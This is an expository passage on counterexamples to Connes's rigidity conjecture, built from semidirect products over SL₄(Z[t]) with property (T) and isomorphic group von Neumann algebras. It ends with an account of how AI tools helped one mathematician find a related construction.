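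Write the group operation of E₀ as addition, although it multiplies the values of characters. Doubling ε_x squares its values, so 2ε_x is the character

F_{ℓ,q} ↦ i^{2F_{ℓ,q}(x)} = (−1)^{ℓ(x)}.

This depends only on ℓ and is the character of X that corresponds to x. We call it ι(x). The characters ι(x) for x in V form a copy of V inside E₀.

We find the rest of E₀ by restricting characters of C₀ to the functions F_{0,q}. These functions have no carry, so they form a copy of Y, whose characters correspond to elements of B. Restriction therefore defines a homomorphism σ from E₀ to B. The character ε_x has the value (−1)^{q(x ⊗ x)} on F_{0,q}, so σ(ε_x) = x ⊗ x. These squares span B, so σ is onto. Its kernel is the copy of V, which consists of the characters that depend only on ℓ.

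So E₀ contains V with quotient B, just as D does. If x ≠ 0, the element (0, x ⊗ x) of D has order 2, but no element of E₀ that σ sends to x ⊗ x has order 2. Any two such elements differ by an element of V, and every element of V doubles to zero, so they all have the same double, ι(x), which is not zero. Therefore E₀ is not the direct sum of its subgroup V and a copy of B.

If one ignores the action of K, it is easy to describe E₀ completely. Each basis vector uₐ gives a copy of Z/4Z generated by ε_{uₐ}. Each pair a < b gives an element of order 2,

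ε_{uₐ} + ε_{u_b} − ε_{uₐ+u_b},

which σ sends to uₐ ⊗ u_b + u_b ⊗ uₐ. E₀ is the direct sum of these infinitely many copies of Z/4Z and Z/2Z. In particular, E₀ is countable. K does not preserve this decomposition, since k sends ε_{e₁} to ε_{e₁+te₂}, which involves two basis vectors and their pair.

### One algebra and two groups

The first two groups in OpenAI's theorem are

Λ = D ⋊ K and Γ₀ = E₀ ⋊ K.

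By Pontryagin duality, the dual of E₀ is C₀. The map Φ satisfies the criterion from the previous section, so

L(Γ₀) ≅ L^∞(C₀) ⋊ K ≅ L^∞(X × Y) ⋊ K ≅ L(Λ).

This isomorphism sends the operators λ(0, k) for k in K to the corresponding operators in the other algebra. It does not do this for the elements of E₀. As a function on X × Y, the character ε_x is i raised to the power ℓ(x) + 2q(x ⊗ x), and the formula for w in the four-point example expresses it through characters with values 1 and −1. In L(Λ) it becomes

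((1 + i)/2) λ(0, x ⊗ x) + ((1 − i)/2) λ(x, x ⊗ x),

where (0, x ⊗ x) and (x, x ⊗ x) are elements of D. One element of Γ₀ is therefore a combination of two elements of Λ, each with a coefficient of absolute value 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Adding characters in E₀ spreads the coefficients out further. The sum of ε_{u₁}, …, ε_{uₙ} corresponds to a product of n expressions of this kind, which expands to 2ⁿ different elements of D with coefficients of absolute value 2^{−n/2}. For n = 20, this gives about a million terms with coefficients of absolute value about 0.001. This fits the criterion of Ioana, Popa and Vaes that non-isomorphic ICC groups with the same factor must have elements whose coefficients are all arbitrarily small.

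It remains to show that the groups are not isomorphic. Since K is torsion-free, every element of finite order in Λ lies in D and has order 1 or 2, so Λ has no element of order 4.

Γ₀ has an element of order 4, namely ε_{e₁}. If ℓ(e₁) = 1, then ε_{e₁} takes the value i at F_{ℓ,0}, and its multiples by 2, 3 and 4 take the values −1, −i and 1 there. So ε_{e₁} has order at least 4, and its order is exactly 4 because functions in C₀ take values modulo 4. Hence Λ and Γ₀ are not isomorphic.

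Λ and Γ₀ are not even commensurable, because every finite-index subgroup H of Γ₀ also contains an element of order 4. H has finitely many translates, so two of the infinitely many elements ε_{u₁}, ε_{u₂}, … lie in the same translate, and their difference ε_{uₐ} − ε_{u_b} lies in H. Twice this difference is ι(uₐ + u_b), which is nonzero, so the difference has order 4.

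## Why the groups satisfy both conditions

Λ and Γ₀ disprove the conjecture only if both groups are ICC and have property (T). These conditions are fairly easy to check for K, the acting group in both semidirect products. Most of the remaining work is proving that Λ = D ⋊ K has property (T).

### The acting group K

To see that K is ICC, take any g ≠ I in K. As with SL₃(Z), only multiples of the identity commute with every Eᵢⱼ with i ≠ j. In SL₄(Z[t]) these are I and −I, and −I does not belong to K, because −1 and 1 differ modulo 3. So g fails to commute with some Eᵢⱼ with i ≠ j. For each polynomial f in Z[t], K contains the matrix u(f) = I + 3fEᵢⱼ. If u(f) and u(h) give the same conjugate of g, then g commutes with u(f − h), and therefore

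3(f − h)(Eᵢⱼg − gEᵢⱼ) = 0.

The last factor is not zero, and Z[t] has no zero divisors, so f = h. Different polynomials therefore give different conjugates, so g has infinitely many conjugates.

K has property (T) because of two theorems. Suslin proved in 1977 that the matrices I + fEᵢⱼ, with i ≠ j and f in Z[t], generate SLₙ(Z[t]) for n ≥ 3. Over F₂[t] this follows from the Euclidean algorithm, but Z[t] has no such algorithm. For example, 2 and t have no common factor, yet no combination 2f + tg equals 1. *Property (T) for noncommutative universal lattices* (Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain, 2008; in print 2010) proves that ELₙ(R) has property (T) for every n ≥ 3 and every finitely generated ring R with 1, commutative or not. Here ELₙ(R) is the group generated by the matrices I + rEᵢⱼ, with i ≠ j and r in R. *An alternative proof of Kazhdan property for elementary groups* (Mimura, 2016) gives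 a simpler proof. By Suslin's theorem, SL₄(Z[t]) equals EL₄(Z[t]), so it has property (T), and K inherits the property as a subgroup of finite index.

*Universal lattices and property τ* calls the groups SL_d(Z[x₁, …, x_k]) universal lattices. The name fits because every commutative ring R with k generators is a quotient of Z[x₁, …, x_k], so EL_d(R) is a quotient of a universal lattice.

K needs only the commutative case of the 2010 theorem. Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain credit that case to earlier work of Shalom and Vaserstein, and a 2006 theorem of Shalom, which Zhou also uses, is enough for K. It applies to n × n matrices over a finitely generated commutative ring when n is at least 2 plus the ring's Krull dimension, a measure of size that is 1 for Z and 2 for Z[t]. The 4 × 4 matrices over Z[t] just meet this requirement, so the tools for the two-group counterexample have been available since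 about 2006.

### Λ is ICC

It is enough to show that every nonzero element of D has an infinite orbit under K. Let (a, k) be a non-identity element of Λ. If k ≠ I, the second coordinates of its conjugates run through all the conjugates of k, of which there are infinitely many because K is ICC. If k = I, then a ≠ 0, and conjugating by elements of K gives (h·a, I) for every h in K.

We begin with a nonzero vector v in V. Choose a coordinate vⱼ that is not zero, and some i ≠ j. The matrix I + 3tⁿEᵢⱼ belongs to K and acts on V as I + tⁿEᵢⱼ, so it sends v to

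v + tⁿvⱼeᵢ.

These vectors are different for n = 1, 2, 3, …, so the orbit of v is infinite.

For B, write each element of V ⊗ V as a 4 × 4 matrix of polynomials in two variables t₁ and t₂ with coefficients in F₂. The tensor f(t)eᵣ ⊗ g(t)eₛ becomes the matrix with f(t₁)g(t₂) in row r and column s. An element k of K then acts on a matrix w by

w ↦ k(t₁) w k(t₂)ᵀ,

with coefficients modulo 2. The left factor acts on the rows and the right factor on the columns.

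Let w be a nonzero element of B. Dividing all its entries by the same power of t₂ does not affect whether two images of w under K are equal, so we may assume that w is still nonzero at t₂ = 0. We pick a row j that is nonzero there and any i ≠ j, and apply I + 3tⁿEᵢⱼ with n ≥ 1. At t₂ = 0 the right factor is the identity, so this only adds t₁ⁿ times row j to row i. Different values of n give different results, so the orbit of w under K is infinite.

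For example, the matrix I + 3tⁿE₂₁ sends e₁ ⊗ e₁ to the square of e₁ + tⁿe₂. Setting t₂ = 0 leaves only the first column of this square, (1, t₁ⁿ, 0, 0), which is different for each n.

A nonzero element of D = V ⊕ B has a nonzero component in V or in B. That component has an infinite orbit, so the element does too, and Λ is ICC.

### Relative property (T)

We also need relative property (T), because the example Z × SL₃(Z) showed that property (T) for K is not enough. The pair (Λ, D) has relative property (T) if every unitary representation of Λ with almost Λ-invariant vectors has a nonzero vector that every element of D fixes. This is weaker than property (T) for Λ. For example, Z² ⋊ SL₂(Z) has relative property (T) with respect to Z², but the whole group lacks property (T) because its quotient SL₂(Z) lacks it.

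Property (T) for K and relative property (T) for (Λ, D) together imply property (T) for Λ. Let ξₙ be almost invariant unit vectors in a representation of Λ. Since D is normal, Λ preserves the subspace W of D-fixed vectors and its orthogonal complement. The complement contains no nonzero D-fixed vector, so by relative property (T) it has no almost invariant vectors. The components of ξₙ in the complement therefore tend to 0, and the components in W are almost invariant. Since D acts trivially on W, W is a representation of Λ/D ≅ K, so property (T) for K gives a nonzero invariant vector in W.

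The proof of the theorem about SL₄(Z[t]) uses relative property (T) in a similar way. Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain look for a few subgroups H₁, …, H_m that generate a group G and for which each pair (G, Hᵢ) has relative property (T). An almost invariant unit vector is then close to the subspace of vectors fixed by Hᵢ, for every i. But in a representation without nonzero invariant vectors, no unit vector can be close to all of these subspaces if they are nearly orthogonal to one another. It is enough that the cosine of the angle between any two of them is below a fixed constant smaller than 1/(m − 1) in every such representation. A variation of this argument with six abelian subgroups covers ELₙ(R) for all n ≥ 3.

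### From vectors to measures on the dual

Because D is abelian, a representation of Λ turns relative property (T) into a question about probability measures on the dual of D. In a finite-dimensional representation π, the unitary operators π(a) for a in D commute, so they have a common orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives a character χ of D, whose value χ(a) is the eigenvalue of π(a). The squared lengths of the components of a unit vector ξ add up to 1, and therefore define a probability measure μ on the characters. The spectral theorem provides such a measure in infinite dimensions too, with

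‖π(a)ξ − ξ‖² = ∫ |χ(a) − 1|² dμ(χ) for every a in D.

The probability μ({1}) of the trivial character is the squared length of the component of ξ that D fixes. If π(a)ξ is close to ξ, then χ(a) is close to 1 with high probability. If K fixes ξ, then μ is invariant under K.

De Cornulier and Tessera (2009), in *A characterization of relative Kazhdan Property T for semidirect products*, show that this translation loses nothing. For a countable group A ⋊ K with A abelian, relative property (T) with respect to A fails exactly when there are probability measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … on Â with these properties:

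- The measures concentrate near the trivial character: for every neighbourhood U of it, μₙ(U) tends to 1.
- None of them gives the trivial character itself a positive probability.
- They are almost invariant under K: for each k in K, the greatest difference between μₙ(k·S) and μₙ(S), over all measurable sets S, tends to 0.

The random characters that ruled out wreath products earlier give measures of this kind, which are even exactly invariant under K.

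Since K itself has property (T), OpenAI can restrict attention to measures that are exactly invariant, and the criterion becomes simpler. Suppose there are a finite subset J of D and a constant c > 0 such that every K-invariant probability measure μ on the dual of D satisfies

Σ_{a∈J} ∫ |χ(a) − 1|² dμ(χ) ≥ c(1 − μ({1})).

Then Λ has property (T), for the following reasons.

1. Property (T) for K supplies a finite set F in K and a number κ > 0 such that, for any vector η orthogonal to the K-invariant vectors, some element of F moves η by at least κ‖η‖. If the elements of F move a unit vector ξ by at most δ, then the component of ξ orthogonal to the K-invariant vectors has length at most δ/κ. Almost invariant vectors for Λ are therefore close to unit vectors ηₙ that K fixes exactly.
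2. Each ηₙ gives a K-invariant measure μₙ. The elements of D still hardly move ηₙ, so the left side of the inequality tends to 0, and μₙ({1}) tends to 1.
3. For large n, ηₙ therefore has a nonzero component that D fixes. K fixes this component as well, because K fixes ηₙ and preserves the subspace of vectors that D fixes. The component is an invariant vector for Λ.

### How often a quadratic function is 1

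The points of the dual of D are the pairs (ℓ, q), which correspond to the functions F = F_{ℓ,q} from V to Z/4Z. The trivial character corresponds to the zero function. In this language, the inequality follows from the claim that every K-invariant probability measure μ satisfies

μ{F : F(e₁) ≠ 0} ≥ (1/7) μ{F : F ≠ 0}.

So if a random function F has a K-invariant distribution and is not always zero, evaluating F at the single vector e₁ detects this with a fixed probability.

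A vector in V is called primitive if it is nonzero and its four coordinates have no common factor of positive degree. For example, (1, t, 0, 0) is primitive, but (t, t², 0, 0) is not, because t divides every coordinate. The row reduction from the previous section takes any primitive vector to e₁, so the primitive vectors form a single orbit of K. Since (k·F)(kx) = F(x) and K preserves μ, the probability that F(x) ≠ 0 is the same number p for every primitive x.

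To count primitive vectors, let V_N be the set of vectors whose coordinates have degree less than N. It has 2⁴ᴺ elements. Let P_N be the number of primitive ones. Every nonzero vector in V_N is the product of a unique primitive vector and the greatest common divisor of its coordinates. There are 2ᵈ polynomials of degree d over F₂, so

2⁴ᴺ − 1 = P_N + 2P_{N−1} + 4P_{N−2} + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹P₁.

Subtracting twice the same formula for N − 1 gives

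P_N = (2⁴ᴺ − 1) − 2(2⁴ᴺ⁻⁴ − 1) = 7·2⁴ᴺ⁻³ + 1.

Thus 225 of the 256 vectors are primitive when N = 2. The other 31 are the zero vector and the products of t or t + 1 with the 15 nonzero constant vectors. As N grows, the share of primitive vectors tends to 7/8.

The final ingredient is a lower bound for quadratic functions of bits. The function xy is 1 at only one of the four pairs of bits, (1, 1). No nonzero quadratic function does worse: a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2 in m ≥ 2 bits is 1 for at least a quarter of the 2ᵐ inputs. This is clear for the constant 1. Otherwise, choose a bit z that occurs in the polynomial and write it as

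r + zs,

where r and s do not involve z. Then s is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 1, so it is 1 for at least half of the choices of the other bits. For each such choice, changing z changes the value of the polynomial, so exactly one of the two values of z makes it 1. That is half of a half, or a quarter of all inputs.

Now suppose that F is not zero everywhere on V_N. A vector x in V_N consists of 4N bits. The units digit ℓ(x) of F(x) is linear in these bits, and the twos digit q(x ⊗ x) is quadratic. At least one of the two digits is not always zero, so F(x) ≠ 0 for at least 2⁴ᴺ⁻² vectors in V_N. At most 2⁴ᴺ⁻³ − 1 of them are not primitive, which leaves at least 2⁴ᴺ⁻³ + 1 primitive vectors with F(x) ≠ 0. Their share among all primitive vectors in V_N is at least

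(2⁴ᴺ⁻³ + 1)/(7·2⁴ᴺ⁻³ + 1) > 1/7.

The average of this share over F is p, because F(x) ≠ 0 has probability p for every primitive x. So p is at least 1/7 of the probability that F is nonzero somewhere on V_N. As N tends to infinity, the latter probability tends to μ{F : F ≠ 0}, which proves the claim.

For the criterion we take J = {(e₁, 0), (0, e₁ ⊗ e₁)}. A character of D equals (−1)^{ℓ(e₁)} at the first element and (−1)^{q(e₁⊗e₁)} at the second, so each digit of F(e₁) that equals 1 contributes |−1 − 1|² = 4 to the sum. The left side of the criterion is therefore at least 4p, so the inequality holds with c = 4/7, and Λ has property (T). Their sum (e₁, e₁ ⊗ e₁) alone would not work, because the character value there is (−1)·(−1) = 1 when both digits are 1.

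In terms of representations, suppose K fixes a unit vector η that is orthogonal to every vector D fixes. Then the squared distances by which the two elements of J move η add up to at least 4/7, so at least one of the elements moves η by at least √(2/7) ≈ 0.53.

With j × j matrices in place of 4 × 4 ones, the share of vectors that are not primitive tends to 2¹⁻ʲ, and OpenAI's argument gives the constant

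(1/4 − 2¹⁻ʲ)/(1 − 2¹⁻ʲ).

This is 1/7 for j = 4 and 1/5 for j = 5, but 0 for j = 3, where a quarter of the vectors are not primitive. So for j = 3, the count does not rule out a quadratic function that is 1 only at non-primitive vectors. Similarly, the argument for 4 × 4 matrices would fail for cubic functions, since xyz is 1 for only an eighth of its inputs.

The count fails for 3 × 3 matrices, but Zhou avoids this problem by using fewer test vectors. Zhou takes, for each of the three coordinates, the vectors in which that coordinate is 1 and the other two are arbitrary polynomials of degree less than N. All these vectors are primitive, so there are no non-primitive vectors to subtract. The squares x ⊗ x of these vectors span the symmetric tensors, so for large enough N a nonzero q gives a nonzero quadratic function on at least one of the three families. This function is 1 on at least a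 quarter of that family, and hence on at least 1/12 of the three families taken together. With this estimate, the construction of Λ and Γ₀ would also work for 3 × 3 matrices.

### Both conditions pass to Γ₀

Γ₀ has the same algebra as Λ, which is enough for it to satisfy both conditions. Λ is ICC, so L(Λ) is a II₁ factor. L(Γ₀) is therefore a II₁ factor too, and Γ₀ is ICC by the theorem of Murray and von Neumann.

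For property (T), the link is a 1985 theorem of Connes and Jones, who defined the property for von Neumann algebras and proved that an ICC group has property (T) if and only if its factor does. Their definition replaces representations by bimodules. A bimodule over a II₁ factor M is a Hilbert space on which M acts by multiplication from the left and from the right, in such a way that the two multiplications commute. M has property (T) if there are a finite subset S of M and an ε > 0 such that any bimodule with a unit vector ξ satisfying

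‖xξ − ξx‖ < ε for all x in S

also has a nonzero vector η with xη = ηx for every x in M. Nothing in this definition refers to a group, so isomorphic factors either both have the property or both lack it.

The proof of the theorem has this outline. Suppose that an ICC group G has property (T), and take a bimodule over L(G). The maps η ↦ λ(g)ηλ(g)⁻¹, for g in G, form a unitary representation of G. A unit vector that nearly commutes with λ(g) for finitely many suitable g is nearly invariant under those g, so property (T) gives a nonzero invariant vector. This vector commutes with every λ(g), and so with all of L(G).

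Conversely, suppose that L(G) has property (T), and let π be a representation of G on a Hilbert space H with almost invariant vectors. Make H ⊗ ℓ²(G) a bimodule by letting λ(g) send ξ ⊗ δ_h to π(g)ξ ⊗ δ_{gh} from the left and to ξ ⊗ δ_{hg} from the right. For x = Σ x_g λ(g), we get

‖x(ξ ⊗ δₑ) − (ξ ⊗ δₑ)x‖² = Σ |x_g|² ‖π(g)ξ − ξ‖².

The coefficients are square-summable, so this is small if ξ is nearly invariant under a large enough finite set of group elements. Property (T) for L(G) therefore gives a nonzero vector Σ η_h ⊗ δ_h that commutes with L(G). Comparing terms gives π(g)η_h = η_{ghg⁻¹}, so ‖η_h‖ is constant on each conjugacy class. Since G is ICC and Σ ‖η_h‖² is finite, only ηₑ can be nonzero. Since π(g)ηₑ = ηₑ for every g, ηₑ is the invariant vector we need.

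This transfer from Λ to Γ₀ is not circular. The proof that L(Γ₀) ≅ L(Λ) uses only the Haar measure and the action of K on the dual groups, and does not assume that either group is ICC or has property (T). The direct proofs that Λ is ICC and has property (T) do not use Γ₀. The isomorphism then implies that Γ₀ is ICC, and we apply the Connes–Jones theorem to Γ₀ only after that. The proof that the groups are not isomorphic compares elements of order 4 and does not depend on any of these steps.

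OpenAI also explains how to verify both conditions without the transfer. This gives a second way to check a claim, examined later, that one of the groups fails them. For ICC, let η be a nonzero element of E₀. If σ(η) ≠ 0, then σ(η) has an infinite orbit in B, and so does η in E₀, because σ respects the action of K. If σ(η) = 0, then η comes from a nonzero vector in V, whose orbit is infinite. For property (T), the single character ε_{e₁} is enough, because its value i^{F(e₁)} determines both digits of F(e₁). |i^{F(e₁)} − 1|² is 2 if F(e₁) is 1 or 3, and 4 if F(e₁) is 2. The probability estimate with 1/7 applies unchanged, since K acts on the same measured space, so the criterion holds for E₀ with c = 2/7. The transfer has the advantage of also working for the later groups Γₙ without a new estimate for each.

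The groups Λ and Γ₀ are finitely generated because they have property (T), although D and E₀ are not finitely generated. Together, K and ε_{e₁} generate Γ₀, because conjugating ε_{e₁} by K gives ε_x for every primitive x, and these characters generate E₀. If they generated only a proper subgroup, some nonzero F in C₀ would vanish at every primitive vector, but we have seen that F(x) ≠ 0 for at least a seventh of the primitive vectors in V_N once N is large. Similarly, K, (e₁, 0) and (0, e₁ ⊗ e₁) together generate Λ.

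## From two groups to infinitely many

The pair Λ and Γ₀ disproves the conjecture, but not the weaker statement that only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share a factor. The last section of OpenAI's chapter disproves that statement too, using an infinite sequence of further groups Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃, …. Their construction uses the same K, the same probability space X × Y and the same action of K on that space, and changes only which bits produce a carry.

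### Starting the carry later

Fix one of the four unit vectors eᵢ. For a point (ℓ, q) of X × Y, write xⱼ = ℓ(tʲeᵢ) and yⱼ = q(tʲeᵢ ⊗ tʲeᵢ). In C₀, xⱼ and yⱼ are the two binary digits of one number modulo 4, so the carry from xⱼ goes to yⱼ. In the new group Cₙ, the carry to yⱼ comes from the bit n places further along:

| n | Bits that produce no carry | Pairs that add modulo 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
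| 0 | none | (x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … |
| 1 | x₀ | (x₁, y₀), (x₂, y₁), (x₃, y₂), … |
| 2 | x₀, x₁ | (x₂, y₀), (x₃, y₁), (x₄, y₂), … |

The same happens in each of the four directions, so 4n bits of ℓ produce no carry.

To write the law for all the bits at once, including the pair bits, let Tₙℓ be the linear function v ↦ ℓ(tⁿv). The addition in Cₙ is

(ℓ, q) ⋆ₙ (ℓ′, q′) = (ℓ + ℓ′, q + q′ + r_{Tₙℓ,Tₙℓ′}),

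where r is the carry from before. For example, let ℓ be 1 at e₁ and 0 at every other basis vector. In C₀ the point (ℓ, 0) has order 4, because doubling it produces a carry at e₁. In C₁ it has order 2, because T₁ℓ = 0: the vectors tv have no constant terms, and ℓ depends only on a constant term.

One can check that ⋆ₙ is a group law by attaching the function F_{Tₙℓ,q} in C₀ to each point (ℓ, q). By the addition rule in C₀, the pairs (ℓ, F_{Tₙℓ,q}) add coordinate by coordinate, so they form a subgroup of X × C₀, which is Cₙ.

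K acts by automorphisms of Cₙ because its matrices commute with the shift of ℓ, which is multiplication by tⁿ. The carry must shift by the same amount in all four coordinates because K mixes them, and the only linear maps from V to itself that commute with all of K are multiplications by a polynomial.

Haar measure on Cₙ is again the distribution of independent fair coin tosses, for the same reason as on C₀. The identity map on X × Y therefore preserves the measure and respects the action of K. Let Eₙ be the Pontryagin dual of Cₙ and let Γₙ = Eₙ ⋊ K. By the criterion for crossed products,

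L(Γₙ) ≅ L^∞(X × Y) ⋊ K ≅ L(Λ) for every n ≥ 0.

Since Λ is ICC and has property (T), the common factor gives both properties to every Γₙ, as it did for Γ₀.

### A copy of Γ₀ with finite index

The map

pₙ(ℓ, q) = F_{Tₙℓ,q}

is a homomorphism from Cₙ to C₀ that respects the action of K and forgets the 4n bits that produce no carry. It is onto, because for any linear function λ on V we can set ℓ(tⁿv) = λ(v) and choose the values of ℓ at the vectors tʲeᵢ with j < n freely. Its kernel Zₙ consists of the points (ℓ, 0) for which ℓ vanishes on tⁿV. Such an ℓ depends only on its 4n free bits, so Zₙ has 2⁴ⁿ elements.

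Composing a character of C₀ with pₙ gives a character of Cₙ, so Eₙ contains a copy of E₀, consisting of the characters that are trivial on Zₙ. Restriction to Zₙ maps Eₙ onto the dual of Zₙ, which also has 2⁴ⁿ elements, so the copy of E₀ has index 2⁴ⁿ in Eₙ. K maps this copy to itself, so Γₙ = Eₙ ⋊ K contains a copy of Γ₀ = E₀ ⋊ K with the same index.

For n = 1, the free bits are ℓ(e₁), ℓ(e₂), ℓ(e₃) and ℓ(e₄), and the index is 2⁴ = 16. The 16 constant vectors c in V give one character (ℓ, q) ↦ (−1)^{ℓ(c)} for each translate of E₀ in E₁. For n = 2, the bits ℓ(te₁), …, ℓ(te₄) are also free, so the index is 2⁸ = 256. The same argument with a smaller shift embeds each Γₙ in Γₙ₊₁ with index 16.

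As an abelian group, Cₙ is the product of C₀ and 4n copies of Z/2Z. The splitting can't respect the action of K when n ≥ 1. If it did, Eₙ would contain a finite nontrivial subgroup that K maps to itself, and Γₙ would not be ICC.

### Recovering n from the abstract group

It remains to show that no two of the groups Γₙ are isomorphic. Elements of order 4 distinguish Γ₀ from Λ, but every Γₙ contains Γ₀ and therefore has such elements too. The index doesn't distinguish the groups either, as OpenAI's reconstruction points out, because a group can be isomorphic to a proper subgroup of finite index. For example, the even integers have index 2 in Z but are isomorphic to Z.

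The abelian groups Eₙ alone cannot distinguish the groups Γₙ, because the Eₙ are all isomorphic. E₀ is a direct sum of infinitely many copies of Z/4Z and infinitely many copies of Z/2Z, so adding another 4n copies of Z/2Z does not change its isomorphism class. An invariant that distinguishes the Γₙ must therefore also use the action of K.

OpenAI obtains one from the doubles in Eₙ. As in E₀, each vector v in V gives an element ι(v) of order at most 2, the character (ℓ, q) ↦ (−1)^{ℓ(v)}. Each vector x also gives the character

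ε_x(ℓ, q) = i^{F(x)}, where F = F_{Tₙℓ,q}.

Squaring its values leaves only the units digit of F(x), which is ℓ(tⁿx), so

2ε_x = ι(tⁿx).

In E₀, every ι(v) is a double. In E₁, ι(te₁) is the double of ε_{e₁}, but we will see that ι(e₁) is not a double.

To find all the doubles, we use the homomorphism σ from Eₙ onto B, which restricts a character to the points (0, q). As before, its kernel is ι(V), and σ(ε_x) = x ⊗ x. Let d be the map from B to V that reads the diagonal of a symmetric table and gives the vector with those bits. The diagonal of x ⊗ x has the bits xₐ² = xₐ, so d(x ⊗ x) = x. Although the definition of d uses a basis, this formula shows that d commutes with K, since the squares span B. Every η in Eₙ satisfies

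2η = ι(tⁿd(σ(η))).

Both sides are additive in η, so it is enough to check the formula on the generators ε_x and ι(v) of Eₙ. For ε_x, the formula is the one for 2ε_x given above, and for ι(v), both sides are 0.

It follows that the subgroup of doubles, 2Eₙ, is ι(tⁿV). The formula also describes the subgroup Eₙ[2] of elements η with 2η = 0. These are the elements for which the table σ(η) has only zeros on its diagonal. Now consider the quotient

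Aₙ = Eₙ[2]/2Eₙ

and count the elements of Aₙ that have a finite orbit under K.

- If σ(η) = 0, then η = ι(v) for some v in V. The classes of these elements form a copy of V/tⁿV in Aₙ. It has only 2⁴ⁿ elements and K maps it to itself, so all its orbits are finite.
- If σ(η) ≠ 0, then σ(η) has an infinite orbit in B, as the proof that Λ is ICC showed. The class of η therefore has an infinite orbit in Aₙ. (σ is well defined on Aₙ because it is 0 on the doubles.)

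So exactly 2⁴ⁿ elements of Aₙ have finite orbits. The number is 1 for Γ₀, 16 for Γ₁ and 256 for Γ₂.

We can compute this number from the abstract group Γₙ alone. K is torsion-free, so Eₙ is the set of all elements of finite order in Γₙ. Any isomorphism from Γₙ to Γₘ respects conjugation and carries Eₙ to Eₘ, elements of order at most 2 to elements of order at most 2, and doubles to doubles. Since Eₙ is abelian, it acts trivially on itself by conjugation, so the orbits of Γₙ on Aₙ are the orbits of K. The isomorphism therefore matches the finite orbits in Aₙ with those in Aₘ, which gives 2⁴ⁿ = 2⁴ᵐ and n = m. Hence the groups in OpenAI's theorem are pairwise non-isomorphic.

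The finite orbits in Aₙ are compatible with the ICC condition because they appear only after we divide by the doubles. In E₁, for instance, the matrix I + tᵐE₂₁ sends ι(e₁) to ι(e₁ + tᵐe₂). Taking m = 1, 2, 3, … gives infinitely many elements, but each differs from ι(e₁) by the double ι(tᵐe₂), so they all have the same class in A₁. The 16 elements of A₁ with finite orbits are the classes of ι(c) for the constant vectors c. K permutes the 15 nonzero classes transitively.

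### The answer to Popa's question

Infinitely many non-isomorphic ICC groups with property (T) have the same factor, L(Λ), so the answer to Popa's finite-to-one question is no. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also records this consequence. Popa's theorem allows at most countably many such groups, and this family is countably infinite, so the theorem's bound cannot be improved. Zhou and *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* each give only one pair of groups, so their counterexamples do not settle Popa's question.

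Other groups besides Λ and the Γₙ also have this factor. The construction works with any nonzero polynomial f over F₂ in place of tⁿ, because multiplication by f also commutes with K. Take f = t² + t + 1. The calculation above gives 256 elements with finite orbits, which form V/fV, so the only Γₙ that could be isomorphic to the new group is Γ₂. Dividing F₂[t] by the multiples of f gives the field with four elements, and K can move any nonzero vector over this field to any other, so the 255 nonzero elements of V/fV form a single orbit. In V/t²V, by contrast, the 15 nonzero multiples of t form an orbit of their own. The new group is therefore not isomorphic to Γ₂, and because the new group has elements of order 4, it isn't isomorphic to Λ either.

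### Earlier infinite families

Among groups without property (T), the closest precedent is the work of Ioana and colleagues, who found an infinite family of groups with the same factor as A ≀ PSLₙ(Z), where A is a nontrivial finite abelian group. Their construction also changes the abelian group while keeping the acting group and its action on a probability space.

Let A = Z/2Z and n = 3, and let Z[1/2] be the group of fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. Doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the integer part shifts its binary digits one place and loses the first digit. On the dual of Z[1/2], doubling is invertible, so no digit is lost, and it amounts to shifting a two-way infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. So Z acts in the same way on the dual of Z[1/2] as on the dual of a direct sum of copies of Z/2Z, one for each integer. By the criterion for crossed products, Z[1/2]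 ⋊ Z has the same algebra as (Z/2Z) ≀ Z.

To replace Z by PSL₃(Z), one chooses an infinite cyclic subgroup S of PSL₃(Z) and takes one copy of Z[1/2] for each coset gS. PSL₃(Z) permutes the copies so that S multiplies its own copy by powers of 2. The resulting semidirect product has the same factor as (Z/2Z) ≀ PSL₃(Z) for every S.

Finite orbits again distinguish the groups. Suppose two subgroups S and S′ give isomorphic groups. The isomorphism induces an automorphism of PSL₃(Z), and Ioana and colleagues show that the image of S under it has a finite orbit on the translates of S′. Some conjugate of this image then shares a nontrivial element with S′. One can choose infinitely many cyclic subgroups such that no two of them are related this way, so they give infinitely many non-isomorphic groups. None of these groups has property (T), because they have the same factor as (Z/2Z) ≀ PSL₃(Z), which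 lacks it.

Without property (T), uncountably many non-isomorphic groups can share a factor, even if the groups are not amenable. Let F be the free group on two generators. Ioana and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Lewis Bowen, the wreath products H ≀ F have the same factor for all nontrivial countable abelian groups H. For a nonempty set S of primes, let H be the direct sum of the groups Z/pZ for p in S. Since F is torsion-free, H ≀ F has an element of prime order p exactly when p belongs to S. The uncountably many choices of S therefore give pairwise non-isomorphic groups. These groups lack property (T) because F is a quotient of each of them. Property (T) thus reduces the number of groups that can share a factor only from uncountably many to countably many.

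## Two other counterexamples

Zhou and Anthropic also disproved Connes's conjecture, each with a single pair of groups. We call Zhou's groups G₁ and G₂, and Anthropic's S₀ and S_τ. Both constructions depend on the same quadratic function of four bits, although they look quite different.

### Who found them and when

Zhou, of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's release, and the paper followed in August. Zhou writes that AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's mathematical guidance. The tools were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Danus, which coordinates several AI agents on one mathematical problem. Zhou then reorganised, revised and checked the material, and used Lean to verify selected parts. Zhou used a model that was already on sale and reached a disproof at about the same time as OpenAI's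 unreleased model.

The main evidence for the date and the independence of the two works is Zhou's own account. Zhou says the acknowledgements in OpenAI's chapter also record that the works were independent, but those in at least one version name only Popa and François Charles.

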